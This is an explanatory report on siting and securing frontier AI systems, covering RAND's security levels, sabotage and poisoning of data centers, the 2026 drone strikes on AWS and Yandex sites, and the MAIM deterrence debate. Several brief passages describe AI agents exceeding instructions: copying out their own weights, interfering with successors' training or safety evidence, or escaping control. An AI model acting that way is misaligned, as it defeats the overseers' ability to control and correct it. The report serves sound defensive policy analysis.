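# Where and how to run capable AI systems: location, isolation and outside oversight

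## What is decided when a capable AI system is given a place to run?

Companies and governments that run powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to decide where to put the computers, how closely to connect them to the outside world, and who may use or examine them. These decisions affect how easily someone can steal, damage or misuse a system, how useful it is, and how much regulators and the public can learn about it.

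Most of what needs protecting is a very large file containing the model weights, the long list of numbers that makes up an AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference, which a computer does by using the weights to perform arithmetic on whatever the user has typed. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run inference, with or without the developer's consent.

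Both jobs usually happen in data centers, buildings full of specialised chips with the power, cooling and cabling they need. Besides finished weights, a data center for training holds training data, proprietary algorithms and checkpoints, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). Checkpoints are snapshots of the half-trained model that let the operator resume after a crash, and each one is also a portable copy of the model. Most of the traffic in such a building runs between its own chips, at volumes that ordinary monitoring tools may not be able to inspect.

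Weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to produce but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the computing cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or less than seven dollars for a million words. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND thought the architecture was harder to protect than the weights, and suspected that a thief could sometimes work it out from them.

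### Site, connection and access

The physical site determines who can reach the machines in person, and whose police, courts and armed forces have power over them. RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes armed break-in and military takeover as well as stolen passwords. RAND also warns that a company's weights will be much harder to secure if its own country's intelligence services have a record of operating against domestic targets.

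The network connection is a separate decision. A system can sit on the open internet, behind a private link, or behind an air gap, meaning that the protected network has no network connection to any outside one. An air gap removes the easy routes in, but not all of them. RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks and planted portable devices among the possible attack methods, and mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a machine.

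Another decision is who may use or inspect the system, and different people need different kinds of access. A customer who types a question has no access to the weights, an engineer may be able to copy or change them, and an auditor may see only logs and test results. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others called cutting the number that far unnecessary or unworkable.

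Where a system runs, how isolated it is and how much outside oversight it gets are separate choices, though people often treat them as one, as when "put it in a bunker" stands in for a whole security policy. A bunker in the desert can serve the public over the internet, and an air-gapped system can run in a basement in a capital city. Wide use doesn't guarantee oversight either, since a service with millions of users may let no outsider examine how it works. Isolation here means the sum of the physical, network and staffing barriers between a system and everything outside it, and an operator can be strict about one kind of barrier and careless about another.

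### What can go wrong

Theft is the first concern in most of the literature because it cannot be undone. Once an outsider has the weights, the developer can no longer monitor or restrict what the model does. RAND identified 38 methods of theft, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and extortion. Some require no break-in. For example, an attacker can send a model many questions through its normal interface and build an imitation from the answers. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had already permanently leaked by 2024. Guarding a site also does little to protect copies kept elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though they will probably confine them increasingly to data centers.

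Sabotage is deliberate damage to an AI system, its training or its infrastructure, by digital or physical means. An attacker might cut the power, or poison a training run by adding corrupted data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The Foundation for American Innovation also includes tampering with checkpoints, and notes that even containing an attack is expensive because computing time is lost while chips sit idle.

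People with permitted access to a model, including the developer's own employees, can misuse it by asking for help with a cyberattack or a weapon. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google judges that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now against misuse by insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends much stricter measures for a later stage. Once AI can do the work of large research teams, Anthropic wants developers' internal controls to bind everyone, including the chief executive. The two positions are compatible because they concern models of different ability, but they show that the group of possible misusers to guard against grows as models improve.

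An AI agent, a model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, can also go beyond its instructions. The danger then comes from inside the barriers. Google wants its security measures to stop a model from copying its own weights out. Anthropic worries that AI systems used within AI companies, known as internal deployment, might interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

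The remaining exposure, loss of outside oversight, differs from the other four because it can happen without an enemy. Outside oversight is the ability of regulators, auditors, legislators, journalists or residents to learn what an operator runs and to object. An operator can end this oversight for everyone by guarding well against the other exposures, since walls, clearances and secrecy also keep out people with legitimate questions.

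### Why reach conflicts with isolation

Isolation makes an AI system safer partly by reducing its operational reach, meaning the people, data, tools and networks it can serve or act on from where it runs. A coding agent that cannot download a software library has less reach, as does a medical model that no hospital can contact. RAND assumed that most commercial uses require constant online availability, and concluded that this limits how far a company can isolate its models.

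A rough calculation shows why the conflict is hard to engineer away. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and each user receives text at 100 bytes a second. With a million simultaneous users, the service sends out 100 megabytes a second, which adds up to the size of the weights in under three hours. An intruder who could disguise weights as answers could easily hide them in that traffic. With a hundred users, sending the same volume takes about three years, and someone monitoring the outgoing traffic has a realistic chance of noticing the theft. RAND's stricter designs therefore include a hardware limit on output. Its experts also disagreed about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and bound to harm legitimate users.

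### One model in four settings

Imagine a single model that writes software and plans laboratory experiments about as well as a good specialist.

When an AI system runs on a public cloud service, anyone with an account can reach it, and an attacker can start from anywhere on the internet, perhaps by becoming a customer. The developer sees the requests, and researchers and journalists can at least test how the model behaves.

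Suppose a bank instead runs a copy of the model on its own servers. Only the bank's staff can access it, and the bank's data stay in-house. But a thief may now target either the bank or the developer, whichever has weaker security, and the developer may see little of what the staff do with the model.

A classified government network has no link to the internet, so its users are officials with security clearances. Ordinary criminals are no longer a threat, but foreign intelligence services have more reason to attack. Cleared inspectors and some legislators may be able to observe the system, but the press cannot, and perhaps not even the developer can.

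In a sealed facility, a small staff works with the model inside one guarded building, on a network that connects to nothing else. That leaves insiders, suppliers, spies who can read stray electronic signals, and states prepared to use force as the possible attackers. People outside the facility know only what the operator chooses to tell them.

These settings cannot simply be ranked from dangerous to safe. Moving the system from the cloud to the bank's servers reduces the number of users but also adds a copy of the weights that somebody could steal.

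### RAND's five security levels

"Secure" means little until one names the attacker. RAND's 2024 report is the origin of the scale that most of this debate now uses, and its method was to define five classes of attacker and then ask what it would take to stop each. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions:

| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Rough size of the operation | Budget, up to |
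|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists with state resources, a year | $10 million |
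| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion |

RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates in SL3 because a solid defence against either costs about the same, although a disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a syndicate and already has access. RAND says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but it is less confident about SL5, saying only that one could plausibly claim such a system stops most of its attackers.

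To decide which protections belong at each security level, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They rated how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned each protection to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it guards against, and made adjustments after further rounds of consultation. Eight methods were likely infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them.

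The lower levels consist mostly of good practice, such as multifactor login and prompt software updates. From SL2, weights also stay on servers and off employees' laptops. SL3 reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights. At SL4 the operator no longer relies on software alone at critical points and adds confidential computing, which processes data in hardware that prevents the machine's owner and operator from reading it. SL5 calls for a completely isolated network for weights outside production use, protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence material, and eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

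These levels are based on expert opinion, and nobody has tested them by experiment. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Regarding the highest levels, some believed that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a determined great power. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

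### How the scale is used in 2026

Google adopts RAND's goals for each security level but not the concrete measures. It recommends its own "Security Level 2+" for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. SL3 applies once AI has substantially accelerated AI research, and SL4 once a model can replace any Google team working to improve AI capabilities. Google chose 2+ for the first group partly because the people who would gain most from a weapons-capable model are too poorly equipped to steal one. That may be true, but it doesn't account for a better-equipped thief who steals the weights and then sells or publishes them.

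Anthropic recommends stronger security, roughly in line with SL4, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that can automate research. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone, because if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies may set the pace of development. Google attaches a similar condition to SL4 and allows itself weaker security where that matches what other developers apply to comparable models. For now, then, the upper levels are more a shared target than a description of the security at any particular facility.

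Others are trying to make SL5, the top of the scale, achievable. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report, proposes a national effort to reach it, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write requirements for that level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scale to research know-how, which building security cannot contain because an employee can give away a valuable technique in a brief conversation. They expect that protecting know-how at levels 4 and 5 would change daily work, with isolated offices and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

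RAND designed its security-level scale only for the theft, copying or imitation of weights. Google and Anthropic extend it to cover unauthorised changes to a model. Google also applies it to AI that might escape human control, but acknowledges that RAND did not design it for that case. An operator could meet every SL5 requirement and still have a customer who misuses the model or a power line that is unprotected.

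## How could an AI data center be sabotaged, and what has happened so far?

A saboteur has many more possible targets than a thief, who needs a usable copy of the weights. Damaging pumps, electrical transformers or training data can be enough to make the model or its computers fail. The victim will notice a fire quickly because it stops the data center within minutes, but a corrupted model may go into service and seem normal for months.

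Two policy reports supply much of the public analysis. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich wrote *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, using interviews and other input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 people over twelve months for *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report for the consultancy Gladstone AI, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and executives at AI companies. In November 2024 they also toured a working data center with former special forces operators, who assessed its defences.

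### Insiders, tampered parts and poisoned data

An insider already has access to the site and its systems, and can open the way for every other kind of attack. Cutting a cable sets off alarms at once, but a small change to training code can pass for an ordinary bug for weeks. Harris and Harris warn that the Chinese state draws on people with family or financial ties to the mainland, including US citizens. National security professionals told them there was a real possibility that China would take what it needs from a leading American lab and then sabotage the lab's further work in a way it could deny. The theft would help with the sabotage, because an attacker who knows a company's technical secrets can choose targets better, as the speaker in FAR.AI's *Security* points out. The speaker also wants operators to treat capable AI systems as a new type of insider, with a degree of autonomy that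 safeguards against disloyal staff have never had to handle.

An attacker can tamper with a chip, cable or cooling unit before it reaches the data center, so that the operator installs the weakness along with the equipment. IAPS lists this among the techniques that defenders neglect. The damage may come years later and look like a manufacturing defect. Harris and Harris single out the small controllers that monitor temperature and power on server boards, because one Taiwanese company makes 70% of them. They think inspecting incoming hardware would help, but would not stop a state that controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control every step from mining the minerals to installing the finished part, which no AI company comes close to doing.

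Poisoned data can ruin a model without harming any equipment. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research showing that the number of corrupted examples needed to compromise a language model during training stays nearly constant however large the training set is. A developer therefore cannot dilute the poison by adding clean text. This is probably the slowest kind of sabotage to detect, because the model may pass every test its developer runs. Late discovery also means that more training must be redone. If bad data entered a 90-day training run on day 10 and the developer noticed on day 80, the last clean checkpoint would be 70 days old.

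### Power, cooling and direct attack

Large AI data centers depend on power and cooling. Racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, and a Help Net Security article gives an estimate of 751 megawatts for the Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Operators would notice a power or cooling failure within minutes, though they might not know the cause. The same article summarizes a model of national AI competition by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, who expect cyberattacks on power and cooling controls to leave less evidence of who was responsible than a physical strike would. Their model is qualitative, so it can't be used to estimate how likely or how costly any of these attacks would be.

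Physical attack is the easiest kind of sabotage to notice, and according to Harris and Harris it is also cheap. A special forces operator told them that a strike that could destroy a key component of such a data center would cost less than $20,000. They then asked the site's head of security how long it would take to get the facility running again. "A year? Six months at least," he replied. Harris and Harris conclude that an attacker with a budget of $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for more than six months. Recovery would take this long in large part because many critical components are on back-order for years. The operator thought that simple, cheap additions to the building could block the lowest-cost versions of the attack.

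Outsiders cannot check this estimate. Harris and Harris removed the details of the method because their sources asked them to, and the cost and repair time are informed guesses that nobody has tested. They are also advocating for the United States to prepare a secure, government-backed project to build AI that surpasses humans at every task, and a consultancy may gain work from official concern about the subject. The estimate could still be right, but these are reasons to look for other evidence.

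### What the two reports recommend

IAPS recommends that Western governments develop a security standard for AI data centers, fund research into neglected defences, arrange for AI companies and governments to share intelligence about cyber incidents and near misses, and move the supply of key components out of China. The economic argument for these measures is that a breach harms competitors and national security as well as the company itself. Because a private company doesn't pay for that wider harm, it will tend to spend too little on prevention. As an example of poor information sharing, IAPS cites a 2023 breach at OpenAI, which the company didn't report to the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

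The IAPS study covers only decisions about planning, building and operating data centers, so it leaves out most of what a developer could do about poisoned data. It is also more about theft than sabotage. Of the three neglected techniques it describes, only tampering with hardware is an obvious way to damage a system. The other two, reading secrets from a machine's electrical emissions and smuggling out weights, are ways to steal information.

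Harris and Harris want people with experience of sabotage operations to help design new data centers. They also suggest having friendly attackers test small prototypes before anyone builds at full scale. They aim to make attacks traceable, so that an attacker has to fear retaliation, but they do not expect a site to be impenetrable.

NIST, the US standards agency, has since begun work on a standard for AI data center security. It took comments on a draft until September 25, 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The draft is preliminary, nonbinding guidance, although Wiley thinks it may shape federal purchasing requirements.

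### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

The best-documented physical attack so far began on Sunday, March 1, 2026, after the United States and Israel launched a joint military campaign against Iran. Iranian drones directly struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Another drone came down near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. The strikes damaged buildings and cut the power, and in some cases firefighting then soaked the equipment.

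AWS groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections, and the zones of a region lie within 100 kilometers of each other (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). The strikes took two of the three zones in the UAE offline, and one in Bahrain. Free Press Journal's *Iran Hits Amazon Web Services Building In Bahrain, Triggers Power Disruption* reports that more than 109 services failed or slowed down in the UAE region, including basic ones such as storage, databases and rented computing power. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, two payments firms and several of the UAE's largest banks reported disruption.

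On March 3, AWS said that recovery in the UAE was making progress. Drone attacks disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March, and on April 1 the Financial Times reported that another Iranian strike had caused damage there (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). A day earlier, Iran's Revolutionary Guards had threatened US companies in the Middle East, naming Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta. Iran also threatened a $30 billion data center in the UAE that belongs to Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure programme, but did not carry out the threat. In April, the loss of a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline. Months later, cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site, and Iranian state media claimed that they had destroyed it (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*).

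AWS announced on September 15 that some of the losses were permanent. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that AWS can no longer recover data that customers stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE zones. Work continued on the two other UAE zones, one of which had survived the first day. AWS gave no date for full service in either country and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. The announcement came six and a half months after the first strike, so the Gladstone estimate of at least six months to repair a damaged site looks plausible. The comparison is loose because repeated attacks and a continuing conflict would slow any repair.

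Iran said it had chosen its target for military reasons. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the Iranian agency Fars as saying that the attack on the Bahrain site was meant to identify the role of such centers in "supporting the enemy’s military and intelligence activities." Oddly, this explanation concerned Bahrain, where Iran's drone missed on March 1, and not the UAE sites that it hit. The US military uses AWS, and runs Anthropic's model Claude on it for some intelligence functions. It is not known whether the strikes affected any military computing. A US Air Force contractor told DefenseScoop that the government keeps its more sensitive workloads in facilities inside the United States, though he accepted that the strikes might have affected some contractors' data.

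Military use also affects whether a data center is a lawful target. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, sets out two conditions for treating a data center as a military target in mitk.am's Armenian-language article *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026). The site must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must bring a definite military advantage. Powering military AI tools could help meet the first condition, so a cloud company that takes on such work may raise the risk to every other customer in the building.

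### Why spare capacity failed in the Gulf and worked in Kyiv

AWS designed its regions to survive the loss of one zone. The design suits fires, floods and power cuts, which rarely strike two well-separated buildings on the same day. But an enemy can target every building in a region, and 100 kilometers is a short distance for a long-range drone.

Protection against losing two zones is also expensive. In a region with three equal zones, an operator that wants to keep all its work running after losing any one zone can use at most two-thirds of its machines, because the other two zones must have room for all the work. If it wants to withstand losing any two, it can use only one-third. Few operators would leave two-thirds of their AI chips idle as backup when computing capacity for AI is scarce, as a cloud executive says it is in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas,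 2026).

Using more distant data centers worked better. Most AWS customers resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, and the data lost permanently had no copy elsewhere. On September 23, 2026, a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data center of MiroHost, a small Ukrainian web hosting firm. Only about one customer in twenty suffered, because MiroHost had reserved enough capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. The firm's president described this to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a *Scientific American* article that the news agency Interfax-Ukraine carried in Ukrainian. MiroHost's spare machines were in countries that Russia was not bombing, while AWS's spare zones in the Gulf were exposed to the same war as the zones they backed up.

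Ordinary site security does little against attacks from the air. Guards, fences and cameras keep out intruders on foot, but chillers and generators often stand in the open. Losing enough of them shuts down a site even if its server halls are intact. An Uptime Institute analyst told Stokel-Walker that operators could put protective screens around such equipment and hang nets to hinder aerial reconnaissance. Companies can detect a drone more easily than they can stop it, because aviation law generally forbids them to jam it or shoot it down without official permission.

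### The strikes in Ukraine and Russia

The attack on MiroHost was part of a Russian campaign. Strikes since September 23 damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Ukraine retaliated against Russian data centers in October, mainly targeting Yandex, a search and cloud company.

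Drones hit the Yandex data center at Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, early on October 8. It was unclear at first whether Yandex was the target. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* notes that the building stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defence industry. A day later, a second strike knocked out several modules of a Yandex data center in Kaluga, which has a design capacity of 63 megawatts. This made it less likely that Yandex had been hit by accident. A third strike followed on October 11 in the Vladimir region, according to 윤 (2026), *드론 한대에 도시 멈췄다…전쟁 표적 된 데이터센터* (in Korean). On October 14 drones targeted a data center in the Saratov region that belongs to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. A high-ranking official familiar with the operation told reporters that Ukraine wanted to show Russians that both sides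 could do this. A senior Sberbank executive said that the attack had not affected operations, and Mint's *Decoded* describes the site as still under construction.

The first strike put an entire zone of Yandex's cloud out of service. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* reports that the company told customers to move to its other zones, but the outage also limited how many new virtual machines and databases they could create. Railway, property and news websites had trouble the same day. Yandex had blurred its four cloud data centers on its own satellite maps, but this did not protect them. Nobody outside the company knows when or why it blurred them.

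These strikes reached computers that had trained AI models. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, and Vladimir housed the third. The two in Sasovo were built on Nvidia's A100 chips, and Yandex had used them to train its language model YandexGPT. The company has not disclosed whether any of the three survived. The Russian researcher Oleg Shakirov told mitk.am that nobody knows how bad the damage is, but that it must be significant because two of the data centers were still off a week after the first strike. Sanctions make the chips hard to replace, so the same damage would probably set Yandex back for longer than it would an American company.

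### What a strike would do to training and inference

Amazon's Gulf sites were commercial cloud sites, and the reported losses mostly affected banking, payments, delivery and business software, so they provide little direct evidence of what would happen to a large AI cluster. Still, the distinction between restoring a service and recovering its data also applies to AI, and it has different consequences for inference and training.

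Inference is fairly easy to move. The weights do not change while people use the model, so an operator that keeps a copy in another region can redirect users there within hours if enough suitable chips are free. The supply of chips is likely to be the limiting factor, as the restrictions at Yandex suggest. If too few are free, the operator has to ration the service or use a smaller model.

Training is harder to move because a single run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Suppose a strike destroys the building on day 60 of a 100-day run. If the developer copies a checkpoint to another site every hour, it loses at most an hour of progress, but it still needs a second cluster of similar size to continue. If it has no second cluster, it has to wait for repairs, which in the Gulf have taken more than six months. Without the outside copy, the developer also loses the 60 days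 of training. Splitting the run between distant sites would reduce the damage from one strike, but the sites would need a link between them, and former cyber operators told Harris and Harris that even private fiber connections between data centers are highly vulnerable to attacks by states.

Recovering from a strike requires at least one copy of the model far away and a way to keep it up to date, but protecting the model against theft favours few copies and few connections. An operator who stores everything in one sealed building can lose the model to a single successful strike.

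## Does a remote or buried site protect an AI project from attack?

A developer worried about a strike could build somewhere harder to reach, such as in a desert or inside a mountain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known analysis of how states might attack each other's AI projects, favours building large data centers far from cities so that an attack would spare city residents. It doesn't claim that distance would protect the data centers, and it opposes burying them because it considers trying to make them safe from a superpower futile and dangerous.

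Dan Hendrycks (director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) argue that states will deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

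### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if only one state had it, that state could develop weapons faster than anyone else. It might find ways to locate submarines that carry nuclear missiles, or to shoot the missiles down, and its rivals could then no longer rely on their nuclear forces for protection.

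Such a lead could develop quickly through what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all AI research without people. Suppose one AI does research at 100 times human speed and its developer runs 10,000 copies. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

A developer that kept control of a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and one that lost control would endanger everybody, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect superpowers to disable a threatening project before it is complete. Large AI projects are fairly easy to damage, so a government that understands its position should expect to lose such a project and therefore has a reason not to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this deterrent already exists and needs only a shared recognition of these facts, not a treaty.

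They give an example of how attacks might escalate:

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, personal devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, secretly degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centers or their power plants |
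| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think that an enemy would probably not need physical strikes to disrupt an AI project. Training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so if an enemy secretly damages a model, its developer may blame the disappointing result on bad luck. They also think that a single undiscovered flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. If they are right, much of the danger has little to do with where the building stands, because a remote or buried site does not slow down hackers.

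### What a remote site does

During the Cold War, the superpowers deliberately placed missile silos and command facilities far from large towns. Hendrycks and colleagues call this principle city avoidance and want to apply it to large AI data centers, so that a strike on one would not endanger a city. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate about deterrence and artificial superintelligence (ASI), Delaney adds that the sites should also be away from important military and civilian infrastructure. An attack would then kill fewer people and be less likely to grow into a wider war.

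If an AI site is far from cities, a strike on it would kill fewer bystanders, which gives an attacker one less reason to hold back. Delaney recommends remote sites to readers who would prefer mutual sabotage to an American race to superintelligence, and for them an easier, more limited attack is an advantage. A company that wants its data center to survive may see this as a drawback. In either case, a remote site puts fewer nearby residents at risk.

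The strikes of 2026 offer little evidence that distance protects a site. Spare capacity in other countries saved most of MiroHost's customers. A remote site in a country at war may be within range of the same weapons as the capital.

### What burial does

One argument against hardening a site is that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. A state could build deep underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long. If a data center took 18 months to build on the surface, it would take 4.5 to 7.5 years to build underground, and the AI race might be over by then. They expect the total cost to reach several hundred billion dollars, some of which the project would otherwise have spent on chips.

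Cooling is another obstacle, because the world's largest supercomputer would produce far more heat than the smaller installations engineers have put underground. Refitting the site would also become prohibitively hard if the project later needed ten times as many chips.

A finished bunker would not protect against hackers or disloyal insiders. An enemy could also sabotage the site during its long construction, or threaten something unrelated to AI unless the work stopped.

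Hendrycks and colleagues give no source or worked estimate for their time and cost figures, so the figures are better evidence that burial would be slow and expensive than of the exact time or cost. The figures are also for an enormous training site. A vault holding a copy of the weights and enough chips to serve a small number of users would be a much smaller project, so burial may be practical for a backup even if it is impractical for training.

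Burial also protects a full-sized data center less than one might expect. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site the size of Amazon's Indiana campus would have to release hundreds of megawatts of heat outside the mountain. It would also need power lines unless it generated its own power underground. An attacker who cannot reach the servers can attack the cooling equipment or the power supply, and Hendrycks and colleagues list power plants alongside data centers as likely targets.

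Some critics take burial more seriously. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that a sufficiently motivated military project might use underground data centers or other sites that are hard to attack by computer or missile. Delaney's later review lists hardened underground sites among the reasons the United States might continue despite attacks, but it also gives two counterarguments. Building the defences would take time and money, and China might catch up in the meantime. And the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon exploded high in the atmosphere could wreck electrical grids and electronics over a wide area, setting AI development back by years. To stop a buried project, an attacker might therefore have to detonate a nuclear weapon over another nuclear power.

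In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that leading AI data centers are so large and give off so much heat that their owners cannot easily put them underground to escape conventional attack. They do not claim that doing so is impossible. The disagreement is mostly about whether a state could finish an underground site in time, and whether it would accept falling behind while building it.

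Few attackers own hypersonic missiles, however. Iran's first strikes on Amazon's sites used drones, as did Ukraine's on Yandex. Most operators also have to consider enemies weaker than a superpower. Against drones, a stronger roof and screens around the cooling equipment may be worth the money, even if they would be useless against China or the United States.

### The secret compound in the desert

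Hendrycks and colleagues direct much of their criticism at a proposal for an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested such a project. In the version Hendrycks and colleagues describe, the government would use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to send AI chips to a compound in the American desert. Leading researchers would work there on a superintelligence meant to give the United States lasting dominance.

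Critics object that satellites would easily spot a remote desert compound and that a first strike could destroy it. China would have no reason to wait for the result, since both outcomes it could expect, American dominance or an AI that nobody controlled, would threaten it. The remote location would also make the project more suspicious, because a huge new power supply in an empty desert has few innocent explanations. Data centers are expensive to hide anywhere, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*.

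The project would also lose many of its researchers if the work were kept secret. Hendrycks and colleagues say that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that many of the other researchers would have trouble getting a security clearance. Excluding all of these researchers would drive talent abroad, and the project would then have to persuade the rest to move somewhere isolated. Hendrycks and colleagues consider security against the most capable states implausible, and recommend enough protection to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak weights for ideological reasons.

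This advice conflicts with efforts to reach SL5, the top of RAND's scale. Delaney argues that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose SL5. Weaker security would let rivals see what a project is doing and give them the option of a cyberattack when they might otherwise use missiles.

That choice increases the risk of theft. Hendrycks and colleagues accept some of this risk because they think it would be far worse if weights that could help build weapons of mass destruction became public, since terrorists could then use them. But a state that steals weights may also fail to keep them secure.

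Hendrycks and colleagues want understandings against fortifying AI data centers, so that the sites stay vulnerable. They argue that even a rumour of fortification could make a rival fear that a bid for dominance had begun. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. A side that felt safe from retaliation might have been tempted to strike first.

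### Would a rival really attack?

All this advice depends on a prediction about how governments will behave, which Delaney breaks into three premises. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though he notes that Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

The first premise is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney thinks this is about 70% likely. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country will get so far ahead. They say China was only about six months behind from 2022 to 2025 and could probably steal an American model. Its nuclear forces might also survive whatever a superintelligence could do to them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, part of a RAND project, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through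 many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would give one country complete control.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. They say states cannot base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong. This gives governments good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government will. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

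Delaney assigns a probability of about 60% to the next premise, that China, expecting to lose its power, would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. The critics' objections to this premise are the most varied.

- **Capability.** Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made the case against credibility in a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr restates it: without nuclear weapons, neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think an attacker needs to. They point to lax security at most AI companies, and to supply chains for chips that a powerful state could block for months or years.
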